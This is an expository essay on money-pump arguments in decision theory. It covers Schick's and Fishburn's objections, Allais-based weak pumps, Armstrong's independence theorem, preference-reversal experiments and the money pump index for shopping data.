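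Mongin argues that replacing the climber's fitness with a roulette wheel would not solve the problem. A full description of the possible states must include everything the agent is uncertain about, so each colour on the wheel could still occur with good, fair or mediocre fitness. He concludes that the argument is restricted in scope, though "by no means invalid". In practice, the tester should ask whether the agent would rank the options the same way after each result. A coffee drinker probably would, because a die roll does not affect how the coffee tastes.

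### Schick's objection to adding up the trades

A loop shows that an agent would accept each trade on its own. In "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986), the philosopher Frederic Schick denied that this commits the agent to accepting all the trades together. The candidate may think each of the dean's swaps is worth $20 and still refuse to pay $60 for all three, since together they only return the contract the candidate already has. A candidate who notices the pattern after two swaps can turn down the third.

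Schick makes the same objection to Dutch books, where the bookmaker assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of their separate values. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* finds this objection earlier, in a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg. With circular preferences, the values of the trades cannot simply be added together, because three improvements in a row amount to no improvement.

The dean never offers the package, however. When he makes his last offer, the candidate has contract B and has already paid $40, which refusing will not bring back. The candidate must now choose between B at a total cost of $40 and A at a total cost of $60, and prefers A. Anyone who refuses at this point is either acting against that preference or no longer has it. Armstrong similarly limits his result to agents who do not change their preferences when they realise what the exploiter is doing. He takes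 people's usual escape as a sign that more than their simple preferences guides them. An agent that foresees the offers from the start needs a different test.

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, reads Schick as proposing a cure for circular preferences, in which the agent looks back over its choices, notices the inconsistency and stops. On that reading, Schick agrees that something was wrong with the preferences and objects only to the claim that the agent must keep paying.

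In 2013, Gustafsson tried to avoid the objection by replacing the series of trades with a single choice. The dean could put all three contracts on the desk and ask the candidate to choose one. Whichever contract the candidate takes, they prefer another, and there is no package of trades to refuse. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues originally argued about Mr. S. However, the dean no longer exploits the candidate, because the candidate doesn't pay anything.

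Piper objects that a single choice cannot reveal a loop. If preferences are what an agent's choices reveal, a candidate who picks A from the three contracts has shown that they most prefer A, and only several choices over time could show a circular preference. This objection depends on identifying preferences with choices, a view that Piper attributes to Davidson and colleagues but rejects elsewhere. A tester who has asked the candidate about each pair beforehand already has evidence of the loop when the dean lays out the contracts. Levy argues instead that opponents can rebuild the standard objections against the single-choice version, and that it is therefore no improvement on the original.

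Armstrong's theorem is about preferences between pairs of options, so it does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Schick's objection is about whether an agent with those preferences would actually hand over the money.

### Fishburn's mixtures

Fishburn agrees that being a money pump is irrational, but finds it hard to imagine a sensible person who understood the game and still played it. He also thinks the argument takes too narrow a view of the agent's options. An agent with preferences A > B > C > A has no best choice among A, B and C, but it might have one among the lotteries that mix them.

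His theory gives each pair of options a number φ(X, Y), which is positive if the agent prefers X to Y and zero if it is indifferent. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y). For lotteries, φ is the average over all pairs of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory allows loops because φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) can all be positive. If d is the sum of those three numbers, the best mixture has these probabilities:

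- φ(B, C)/d for A
- φ(C, A)/d for B
- φ(A, B)/d for C

So each option's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. If all three preferences are equally strong, the best mixture gives each option a one-in-three chance.

For the employee with the loop of pay rises, Fishburn chooses values of φ that make the three preferences 0.1584, 0.0455 and 0.1388. The formula then gives a 13% chance of the first option (the likely 6% rise), a 41% chance of the 8% option and a 46% chance of the 10% option. Fishburn's general claim is that a mixture may be "preferred or indifferent" to everything else, and with a loop of three options his theory makes it exactly as good as each of them. Since the employee prefers nothing to the mixture, it is a reasonable place to stop.

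A reader put Fishburn's argument to Armstrong, who answered that the exploiter need not offer the mixture. An agent with fixed preferences can still trade around the cycle if the exploiter is the only trader and offers only the pure options. Armstrong called these conditions restrictive.

He could have given a stronger answer, because even an agent that already holds the best mixture M is open to a strong pump. It likes M and B equally, prefers A to B, and likes A and M equally:

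A > B ~ M ~ A

This is the same pattern as the coffee drinker's. Before any of the lotteries is drawn, the exploiter can swap the agent's M for B, charge a little to swap B for A, and then swap A for M. The agent can refuse the two tied swaps, unless adding a trinket is enough to break the ties.

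## Building a weak pump from a violation of independence

An exploiter cannot lead an agent with complete and transitive preferences through a cycle of trades, so no strong pump works on it. The agent can still pay and gain nothing if a lottery is drawn between two trades. If it violates independence, it may pay to change its lottery ticket before the draw and then want to undo the change afterward.

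### The Allais choices

The best-known violations come from questions that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, changed the figures to make the arithmetic easier. A person chooses first between 1A and 1B, then between 2A and 2B, and gets nothing if the chosen option does not pay out:

| Option | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
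| 1A | $24,000 | Certain |
| 1B | $27,000 | 33/34 |
| 2A | $24,000 | 34% |
| 2B | $27,000 | 33% |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B because it is certain, but prefer 2B to 2A because the chances are nearly equal and the prize is bigger. Three steps show that this violates independence:

1. Mix 1A with "nothing", giving 1A a probability of 0.34. The result is a 34% chance of $24,000, which is 2A.
2. Mix 1B with "nothing" in the same proportion. Since 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33, the result is a 33% chance of $27,000, which is 2B.
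3. Compare the preferences. An agent that prefers 1A to 1B must, by independence, like 2A at least as much as 2B, but this agent strictly prefers 2B.

No utility function fits these preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($24,000) > 33/34 · u($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34u($24,000) > 0.33u($27,000), but the second preference requires the reverse inequality. The contradiction arises whatever the two utilities are, so supposing that the last $3,000 is worth less to the agent than the first does not remove it.

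A tester who makes up new figures must scale both chances in the first pair by the same factor to get the second pair. Suppose 1B offered only a 90% chance of $27,000, while 2A and 2B stayed as they are. Someone for whom $24,000 has 93% of the utility of $27,000 would then prefer the sure $24,000 in the first pair and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second. These preferences are consistent with independence, because the second pair is no longer a scaled-down copy of the first.

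### How often people choose this way

Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect. In Allais's example, a person prefers 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, but prefers a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found the effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15.

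The effect is more likely when the two prizes are close in size, as Yudkowsky's are, and when they are large but hypothetical. With large real prizes, people most often took the safer option in both pairs, which is consistent with independence. The effect is also less likely when the experimenter describes the lotteries in stages, which is how the agent in a weak pump faces them. A tester should therefore describe the options in the same form in the questions and in the trades.

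Random errors can also produce the pattern, even in an agent with consistent preferences. Scaling down both chances shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options, so an error too small to change the first choice may change the second. In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to put values on the lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect.

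Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that the valuation method is itself biased. They propose a stricter test of choices that counts one option as preferred only if people choose it more than half the time. Of the 143 designs, 41% still show the common-ratio effect by this test and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each pattern appears 10% of the time, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the figures used. A tester with a single agent can apply the same rule by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer.

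### The die and the switch

Yudkowsky turns the four options into a game. At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game is over and the agent gets nothing. Otherwise, a switch determines what happens at 12:05. Setting A, the sure setting, pays $24,000. With setting B, the risky setting, someone rolls a 34-sided die, and the agent gets $27,000 unless it shows 34.

The switch starts on the sure setting, so before noon the agent has a 34% chance of $24,000 (2A). It prefers 2B, so it pays the exploiter a cent to move the switch to the risky setting. In Yudkowsky's story, the die then shows 12. The agent must now choose between $24,000 for certain (1A) and a 33/34 chance of $27,000 (1B). It prefers 1A, so it pays another cent to move the switch back.

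| First die | Probability | Result without trading | Result with the trades | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 34 | 0.34 | $24,000 | $24,000 less 2 cents | 2 cents |
| 35 to 100 | 0.66 | Nothing | Nothing, less 1 cent | 1 cent |

The agent loses an average of 0.34 × 2 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.34 cents. It loses at least one cent however the die lands, because it pays the first cent before the roll.

This is a weak pump because in both rows the agent ends up with what it would have held without trading, minus the charges. It is not a strong pump because the die is rolled between the two trades, and after the roll nobody can restore the 34% chance of $24,000 that the agent started with. The exploiter needs a new game to run the pump again.

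The exploiter also could not make both trades before the roll or both after it, because the agent's preferences contain no loop at either time. Before noon, the agent prefers the risky setting and would not pay to leave it. After a roll of 34 or less, it prefers the sure setting and would not pay to switch to the risky one.

In *Zut Allais!*, a follow-up to the first post, Yudkowsky (2008) explains the switch in terms of distances between probabilities. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the step from 33% to 34% is as large as the step from 99% to certainty. The agent in the game gives extra weight to a step that ends in certainty. When it learns that the die shows 34 or less, the 34% chance becomes certainty and the 33% chance becomes 33/34, so the two settings look further apart to it than before the roll.

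One reader of the follow-up said he would gladly pay the second penny, since the exploiter would then owe him $24,000. The game may be well worth playing, but if he had never touched the switch, he would have had the same $24,000 and saved both pennies.

### Whether certainty has a value of its own

Other readers thought certainty was worth something in itself. One of them added a term for it to the first inequality:

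u($24,000) + u(certainty) > 33/34 · u($27,000)

The second inequality stays the same because neither 2A nor 2B is certain. The two inequalities are now compatible if certainty is worth enough to make up the difference.

This defends the answers to both questions, but it does not explain why anyone would pay both cents. In the die game, the sure setting also gives the agent a feeling of certainty between a successful roll and the payment at 12:05. If an agent that values this feeling leaves the switch alone, it has a 34% chance of getting both the feeling and the money. By the inequality above, that is better than a 34% chance of the risky setting, so the agent should refuse the first trade.

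Such an agent satisfies independence if the description of each outcome includes everything the agent cares about, as Gustafsson requires. It regards the die game and a ticket that settles everything in one draw as different options. The trades can therefore rule out an explanation that the questionnaire cannot. If the agent pays the first cent and then the second, valuing the feeling of certainty does not explain its choices.

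### Independence II

To connect weak pumps with independence in general, *Money pumping* replaces the axiom with one that compares two lotteries branch by branch. Armstrong calls it Independence II. For any A, B, C and D, and any p from 0 to 1:

The agent strictly prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)D only if it strictly prefers A to B or C to D.

An agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer the first lottery's prize in at least one branch. The agent in the die game violates this. It prefers the ticket with the risky setting to the ticket with the sure setting. But if the roll succeeds, it prefers the sure setting, and if the roll fails, both tickets give nothing.

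Ordinary independence follows from Independence II if preferences are complete. Suppose that A ≥ B, but that pA + (1−p)C ≥ pB + (1−p)C does not hold. By completeness, the agent must then strictly prefer the second mixture:

pB + (1−p)C > pA + (1−p)C

Independence II now requires either B > A or C > C. Nothing is strictly preferred to itself, so B > A. That contradicts A ≥ B, so ordinary independence holds.

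The step to a strict preference requires completeness. Without it, the agent might have a preferential gap between the two mixtures. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) lists this case, in which the agent likes A and B equally but cannot rank the mixtures, among the possible violations of independence. Independence II permits such a gap, and the exploiter then has no strict preference to charge for.

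A commenter on Armstrong's post claims that the derivation needs only a weak form of completeness, in which the agent can compare every lottery with itself. But the commenter starts from a version of Independence II that uses "at least as much as" instead of strict preference, and deriving that version from the original requires full completeness.

### Why continuity drops out

Armstrong first derived Independence II from all four axioms, by way of expected utility. If the first lottery has the higher expected utility, then

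p[u(A) − u(B)] + (1−p)[u(C) − u(D)] > 0

and at least one of the differences in brackets must be positive. This is quick, but the utility function exists only if preferences satisfy continuity. After a discussion with a reader, Armstrong added that an exploiter doesn't need this derivation. The exploiter only needs to know that an agent violating ordinary independence also violates Independence II, and the argument from completeness establishes that.

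The derivation in the other direction can do without continuity too. Suppose that neither A > B nor C > D, so that by completeness B ≥ A and D ≥ C. Applying ordinary independence twice, once to each branch, gives

pB + (1−p)D ≥ pA + (1−p)D ≥ pA + (1−p)C

By transitivity, the agent likes the first lottery at least as much as the last, so it cannot strictly prefer the last, as Independence II requires. The two axioms are therefore equivalent for complete and transitive preferences.

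### Why independence protects the agent

By Armstrong's theorem, an agent with complete and transitive preferences is immune to weak pumps if and only if its preferences satisfy independence. Suppose first that an agent satisfies all three axioms and holds a lottery L, which a draw will turn into L₁ with probability p and L₂ otherwise. The exploiter offers to replace L with M, which the same draw will turn into M₁ or M₂, and charges for the improvement. The agent pays because it prefers M to L.

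By Independence II, M₁ > L₁ or M₂ > L₂. Suppose M₁ > L₁ and the draw gives the first outcome. The agent now has M₁, which it strictly prefers to the L₁ it would have had without trading. It will accept later trades only for things it likes at least as much as M₁, so by transitivity it will strictly prefer whatever it ends up with to L₁. The exploiter therefore cannot bring it back to L₁, and the series is not a pump.

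If M₁ is itself a lottery, the same reasoning applies to its draw, so there is always some run of outcomes along which the agent stays ahead. An exploiter may profit on other runs, but that profit is not guaranteed.

This argument assumes that the agent strictly gains before the draw. An exploiter might instead begin with a swap the agent is indifferent to and charge only afterwards. Armstrong allowed in a comment that, without continuity, an agent might satisfy independence and still be open to a weak pump. On the axioms alone, this can happen.

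Suppose an athlete ranks certain gold above all other prospects, ranks the certainty of no medal below them, and is indifferent among the rest. These preferences are complete, transitive and independent. The athlete has a ticket that pays gold on heads and silver on tails, and doesn't mind swapping it for one that pays silver on heads and no medal on tails. After the coin lands, the athlete prefers gold to silver if it is heads, and silver to no medal if it is tails. Either way, the exploiter can reverse the swap with a trade that the athlete finds advantageous.

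The athlete's preferences leave no room for an ordinary price, however. Gustafsson shows that the problem disappears for agents that care about money in the usual way. Suppose that A > B but that the agent is indifferent between pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C, with p strictly between 0 and 1. His argument has three steps:

1. There is a soured A⁻, such as A less a cent, for which A > A⁻ > B.
2. Losing a cent in one branch makes the whole lottery worse, so pA + (1−p)C > pA⁻ + (1−p)C.
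3. By transitivity, pB + (1−p)C > pA⁻ + (1−p)C, even though A⁻ > B. This violates independence.

An agent that satisfies independence and dislikes losing a cent in any branch therefore keeps its strict preferences when the options are mixed with something else. If it would later pay to get back from M₁ to L₁, and likes L₂ at least as much as M₂, it must strictly prefer L to M before the draw, so it would have refused the first swap. The assumptions that let the exploiter charge the agent thus take the place of continuity.

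### Selling a contract and reversing it

For the other half of the theorem, suppose that the agent violates independence. It then also violates Independence II, so for some lotteries and some p,

pA + (1−p)C > pB + (1−p)D, although B ≥ A and D ≥ C

The agent starts with pB + (1−p)D. Before the draw, the exploiter sells it a binding contract to exchange B for A, or D for C, once the result is known. The contract turns its holdings into pA + (1−p)C, which it strictly prefers, so it pays. After the draw, the exploiter offers B back for A, or D back for C. The agent accepts because it likes what it gets at least as much as what it gives up. Whatever the draw, it ends with the same B or D it would have had without trading, but has paid for the contract.

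In the die game, the first cent buys the contract and the second pays for reversing it:

| In the proof | In the die game |
|---|---|
| The draw | The hundred-sided die |
| p | 0.34 |
| A | A 33/34 chance of $27,000 (the risky setting) |
| B | $24,000 for certain (the sure setting) |
| C and D | Nothing |
| pB + (1−p)D | A 34% chance of $24,000, which the agent starts with |
| pA + (1−p)C | A 33% chance of $27,000, which it pays a cent to get |

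The letters in the proof are the reverse of the labels on the switch, since setting B provides A. After a roll above 34 there is nothing to reverse, because C and D are the same. After a lower roll the agent strictly prefers B to A, so the exploiter can charge a second time. If the agent liked them equally, the exploiter could collect only the first cent.

Armstrong also claims that a strict weak pump requires strict preferences in both branches, B > A and D > C. The die game does not satisfy this, although the agent gains from every trade it makes. The exploiter can meet the condition by making C a fraction of a cent worse than nothing, which is small enough that the agent still wants the contract. If the roll fails, the exploiter hands the fraction back.

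A tester can build a weak pump in five steps:

1. Find two prizes and a third option for which the agent's preference changes when it mixes each prize with the third option.
2. Choose an event with the right probability, such as a roll of 34 or less, and let it decide both mixtures.
3. Start the agent with the mixture that contains the prize it likes better, or equally well, on its own.
4. Before the draw, charge it for a swap to the other mixture.
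5. If the event happens, offer to swap the prizes back.

The second step is essential, because the exploiter can restore what the agent would have had only if the same event decides both tickets.

### Allais's other example

Allais's more famous example has a different structure and needs one more question. Gustafsson gives it with these prizes, where the columns show the probability of each result:

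| Option | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| L4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both options in a pair give the same result. In the remaining 11% of cases, each pair offers a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. These preferences violate independence, but they do not show which pair the exploiter should use.

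The tester must therefore find out which of these two prizes the agent prefers on its own. If the agent likes the sure million at least as much as the 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, the tester should start it with L3. The agent pays to swap L3 for L4 and, if the 11% event happens, swaps back to the sure million. If the agent prefers the 10-in-11 chance, the tester should start it with L2. The agent pays to swap L2 for L1 and, if the 11% event happens, trades the sure million for the 10-in-11 chance. Completeness guarantees that at least one of the two pumps is available.

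One way to try to avoid the extra question is to toss a coin, an idea that goes back to Howard Raiffa. The agent gets L2 on heads and L3 on tails. After the toss, the agent pays to swap L2 for L1, or L3 for L4. Before the toss, it has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps, so it has paid for a lottery with the same odds.

In a footnote to his 2020 paper, Gustafsson called a scheme of this kind a money pump. He withdrew the label in his 2022 book because the agent doesn't always end up with less. If the coin lands heads, for instance, the agent may get a million where L2 would have given it nothing. In the book, he repairs the scheme by having the agent pay at the start to avoid the later offers, but the repair works only on an agent that foresees them.

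### Preferences before and after the draw

The proof assumes that the agent ranks A and B the same way after the draw as before it. The tester learns before the draw that the agent likes B at least as much as A, and the exploiter uses that ranking afterwards to reverse the contract. A reader of *Money pumping* objected that Armstrong had not stated this assumption. If the agent prefers A to B and C to D once the result is known, it will refuse to trade back, and the exploiter will only have sold it a ticket it wanted.

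Gustafsson states the assumption explicitly and holds preferences fixed throughout each series of trades. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay that rejects the axiom, adds that the agent must ignore the branches that did not happen. This requirement is disputed.

In the die game, the assumption concerns an agent that has set the switch to risky and then seen the die show 12. Its earlier choice of 1A over 1B does not establish what it will do now, because it made that choice before any die was rolled. The tester should therefore ask whether the agent would pay a cent to move the switch back from risky once the die has shown 34 or less.

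## How often each pump can be run and how much it takes

An exploiter can repeat a strong pump immediately, because each round leaves the agent where they started but with less money. After the candidate loses $60 in one round, the dean can repeat his first offer, since the candidate's preferences still form the same loop.

A weak pump uses up a lottery, so the exploiter in the die game needs a new game for each run. More generally, *Money pumping* limits the exploiter to one run per set-up, where a set-up is the holdings, pending lotteries and offers that the run needs. A set-up may recur regularly or not at all.

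The exploiter can rarely afford to create set-ups. The agent's starting ticket in the die game pays $8,160 on average, so giving tickets away to collect a cent or two would lose far more than it earned. Selling them at a fair price would leave the exploiter owing $24,000 in about one game out of three. Weak pumps therefore depend mostly on lotteries that the agent would hold anyway, such as a weekly raffle or a crop that may fail. But an agent with tickets for ten separate draws gives the exploiter ten set-ups on the same day.

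### Adding up the losses

The total loss from a strong pump is the fee per round multiplied by the number of rounds. The rounds stop when the agent runs out of money or its preferences change. A candidate with $6,000 who pays $60 a round can pay for 100 rounds.

This calculation assumes that the candidate has no other income and would still pay $20 for each swap when down to their last $60. They might well pay less as their money runs down. If they will pay only 1% of what they have left per round, the first round still costs $60, but after 100 rounds they have $6,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about $2,196.

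The average total loss from a weak pump is the average loss per set-up multiplied by the number of set-ups. In the die game, the exploiter charges one cent per trade. An agent that accepts every offer is certain to lose one cent in each game and has a 34% chance of losing a second, so it loses 1.34 cents on average. Over 1,000 games, each with its own roll, it is certain to lose $10 and loses $13.40 on average. The total will usually be within 30 cents of that average.

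Over those 1,000 games the agent also wins about $8.2 million, as it would have without trading. Its preferences would probably change as it got richer, since someone with several million dollars more may no longer prefer a sure $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000.

The strong pump takes far more in these examples, but mainly because the dean charges more. Suppose the agent in the die game would pay $10 each time to move the switch. Its average loss per game is then

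0.34 × $20 + 0.66 × $10 = $13.40

The agent loses an average of $67 over five games, which is more than the candidate loses by stopping after one round. At one game a day, the agent loses about $4,900 a year. Even at a cent per trade, its average total loss passes $60 at the 4,478th game.

### Many lotteries and no exploiter

An agent that faces many lotteries has a reason to follow expected utility even if nobody tries to exploit it. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, keeps the other three axioms and replaces independence with weaker conditions. His argument relies on a large collection of separate gambles being less uncertain, relative to its size, than a single gamble.

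Armstrong measures outcomes with a utility function chosen in advance. He measures the spread of a lottery by its standard deviation, which is roughly how far its results typically fall from their average. The argument has three conditions:

- The agent will choose n times whether to accept a lottery. The draws are independent of each other, every lottery has the same average gain β, which is above zero, and no standard deviation reaches some fixed limit K.
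- The agent treats a narrow lottery almost like a sure thing. For any fraction ε, however small, there is a δ such that the agent prefers a lottery with average μ to a certain (1−ε)μ whenever the standard deviation is below δμ.
- The agent does not love risk. It never prefers a lottery with a positive average μ to getting μ for certain.

The proof then compares accepting everything with refusing a substantial share:

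1. If the agent accepts all n lotteries, its average total gain is nβ. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent lotteries add up, so the standard deviation of the total is below K√n.
2. The average grows in proportion to n, but the limit on the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. Once n reaches (K/βδ)², the standard deviation is below δnβ. The agent then prefers the whole collection to a certain (1−ε)nβ.
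3. If the agent refuses more than εn of the lotteries, the rest have an average total below (1−ε)nβ. Since the agent does not love risk, it likes them less than a certain (1−ε)nβ.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers accepting everything to refusing that many. It must therefore accept at least a share 1−ε of the lotteries.

Suppose β is 1, K is 10, and the agent's δ is 0.1 for ε = 0.05. The argument applies once n reaches 10,000. The average total is then 10,000 with a standard deviation below 1,000, and the agent can refuse at most 500 lotteries. Armstrong extends the result to lotteries with different averages, provided all the averages exceed β. The agent must then accept lotteries that together account for nearly all the average gain on offer.

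The same reasoning can stop the weak pump in the die game. Suppose the agent's utility is the amount of money it has. After a successful roll, compared with the sure setting, leaving the switch on the risky setting gains the agent $3,000 with probability 33/34 and otherwise loses it $24,000, for an average gain of about $2,206. An agent might refuse a single gamble like this, but over 1,000 successful rolls the average total gain is $2.2 million, with a standard deviation of about $144,000. An agent that considers all the rolls together will leave the switch on the risky setting, so the exploiter can't collect the second cent.

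This works only if the draws are independent. If one coin toss decided all 10,000 lotteries, the spread of the total would grow as fast as its average, and the collection would be as risky for its size as a single lottery. The agent also has to consider the total, because someone who judges each lottery alone as it arrives can keep refusing them.

The argument requires far more repetitions when prizes are large and unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of gaining 1,000,000 has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1,000. With δ still at 0.1, the argument applies only after about 100 million such lotteries, which is more than anyone will face.

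Armstrong accepts this limit in *In conclusion* (2009). He recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions, but not for extreme ones that an agent faces only once or a few times. One of his examples is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and offers a tiny chance of an astronomically large reward. No exploiter can repeat the case, and there are too few similar gambles for the risk to average out. In such cases, he writes, expected utility is "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity".

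Armstrong would penalise lotteries with enormous standard deviations in such cases, and return to expected utility as the cases became more common. His rule of thumb is to return when the agent can no longer avoid money pumps just by watching for them. Whether an inconsistency is any more rational because it rarely loses the agent money is a separate question.

### Trading unplayed bets in a circle

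Psychologists have found a loop in many people's answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a lower chance of a large win. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately.

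Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal. In the first experiment, with 173 students and imaginary bets, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

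In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real winnings of between 80 cents and $8. They made each choice and set each price three times, and only the last answers counted. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 students and urged them to make their answers consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the interviewer had explained how their answers made them a money pump, and two refused to change anything.

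One interview, which Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, goes through the trades. Bet A offered an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B offered a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The student preferred to play B, but priced A at 550 points and B at 400. Lichtenstein, who held both bets, proposed three trades:

| Trade | Student gives | Student gets | Change in points so far |
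|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 points | Bet A | −550 |
| 2 | Bet A | Bet B | −550 |
| 3 | Bet B | 401 points | −149 |

The student's answers form a loop:

B > A ~ 550 points > 401 points > B

At the end, Lichtenstein has both bets back and the student has 149 points fewer. Nobody has spun the roulette wheel that decides the bets, so this is a strong pump even though the student is trading lotteries. Lichtenstein could sell him bet A again immediately.

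Readers of Armstrong's argument about many lotteries disagreed over this kind of trading. One thought that people who handled many tickets would start to think about average returns, and their preferences would become consistent. Another replied that people trade the same tickets each time, as if someone repeatedly sold a chocolate bar, swapped it for a bag of sweets and bought the sweets back. The reply is right as long as nobody plays the bets, because ten thousand rounds with the same two bets still involve only two lotteries, so no risk averages out.

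After the second trade, before the round was over, the student said "I'm losing money", but he still agreed to sell bet B for 401 points because he thought it was worth less. He then saw that Lichtenstein could go on indefinitely and said he might change an answer. When she pressed him, he could not honestly say that he would be happier playing A, or that he would part with it for less than 400 points. The trades were a demonstration, and Lichtenstein and Slovic report no payments from them.

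The prices in this experiment were the lowest at which the students would sell. People often ask more for a bet they own than they would pay for it, so someone who would sell a bet for 550 points might not buy it at 550. The student did agree to buy at that price, but a tester should ask for the highest buying price of the long shot and the lowest selling price of the safer bet. Reversals were less common in the second experiment, which used buying prices, but 46 of 66 students still reversed in the expected direction at a higher rate than in the opposite one.

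Reversals also occur when people risk their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people completed 53 games with chips worth 5 to 25 cents. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they put a higher price on the other one 81% of the time. This experiment did not include the circular trades, although one of Armstrong's readers cited Lichtenstein and Slovic as evidence that Las Vegas gamblers had money pumped out of them. The players lost an average of $2.36 a game through ordinary play.

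### Experiments with real losses

Later researchers connected these reversals with arbitrage, the practice of profiting from inconsistent prices. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) studied the connection in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made participants pay for their inconsistencies.

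*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment by Chu and Chu. Participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through a cycle of trades that lost them money. They then answered the same questions again, and lost more money if their answers still conflicted. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they remained careful when the experimenters gave them new bets.

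The trades were compulsory, so participants could protect themselves only by changing their answers. The experiment therefore shows that people will revise stated preferences that cost them money, but not how many rounds they would have accepted if they had been free to leave.

According to Loomes and colleagues, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson carries over to imaginary choices, including lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the long shot. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren got similar results by teaching participants about money pumps with hypothetical examples, without taking money from them.

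### The money pump index

Shopping records can be used to estimate roughly how much an exploiter could take outside the laboratory. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) infers preferences from what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, they must prefer the first.

Suppose someone buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2. Later, when apples cost $2 and pears $1, they buy two apples and one pear. They spend $5 each time, although the other basket would have cost $4. Their purchases imply that they prefer each basket to the other. An exploiter could buy the cheaper basket and sell the shopper the more expensive one each time, making $1 per trade and having no fruit left after both trades.

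The money pump index is the exploiter's profit as a share of the shopper's spending, here $2 out of $10, or 20%. For baskets x and x′ bought at prices p and p′, it is

[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′)

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The shopper's preferences form a loop, as in a strong pump, but the exploiter has to wait for both sets of prices to return before running it again.

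Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households in an American city, grouped into four-week periods. They found inconsistencies in 396 households, typically in two of the 325 pairs of periods. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. It was higher for older, poorer, less educated or smaller households.

Nobody made these trades, and Echenique and colleagues call the exploiter "a fictional character". The 6% estimates what a shopper who accepted the trades would lose in one round, not in a year. The inconsistencies also might not be real, since the recorded shelf prices leave out discounts such as coupons. Echenique and colleagues found that price errors the size of these discounts could explain the results in every case. However, their test rarely rejects that explanation. Even when they assumed errors a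 fifth as large, it did so in only about 5% of cases.

A household's score on the money pump index was originally the mean or median over all its inconsistencies. Because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four periods. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) later proved, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment*, that the mean and median are too hard to compute for large data sets. They proposed using the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find efficiently.

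Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, show that an average can also mislead, because it can rise when a shopper becomes more consistent. In one of their examples, a shopper's four inconsistencies are worth $2, $1, $2 and $1, an average of $1.50. A slight change in one purchase removes the two $1 inconsistencies and raises the average to $2. The largest value can understate how much an exploiter could take. If three inconsistencies are worth $4, $5 and $4, an exploiter may do best by ignoring the $5 one and using the other two, for a total of $8.

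Lanier and colleagues therefore measure the most an exploiter could take in total without losing money in any period. Of the three measures, theirs is the closest to the total loss from a pump, and it is easy to compute.

The condition about losing money is needed because an exploiter could profit overall from a shopper whose preferences may be consistent. Suppose a shopper buys one apple and one pear at $1 each, then buys two of each at $2 each during a festive season. An exploiter who traded against these purchases would lose $2 the first time and make $4 the second, for a profit of $2. But the shopper may just want more fruit during the festivities. In the first period, the larger basket cost more than they spent, so they never turned it down in favour of the smaller one.

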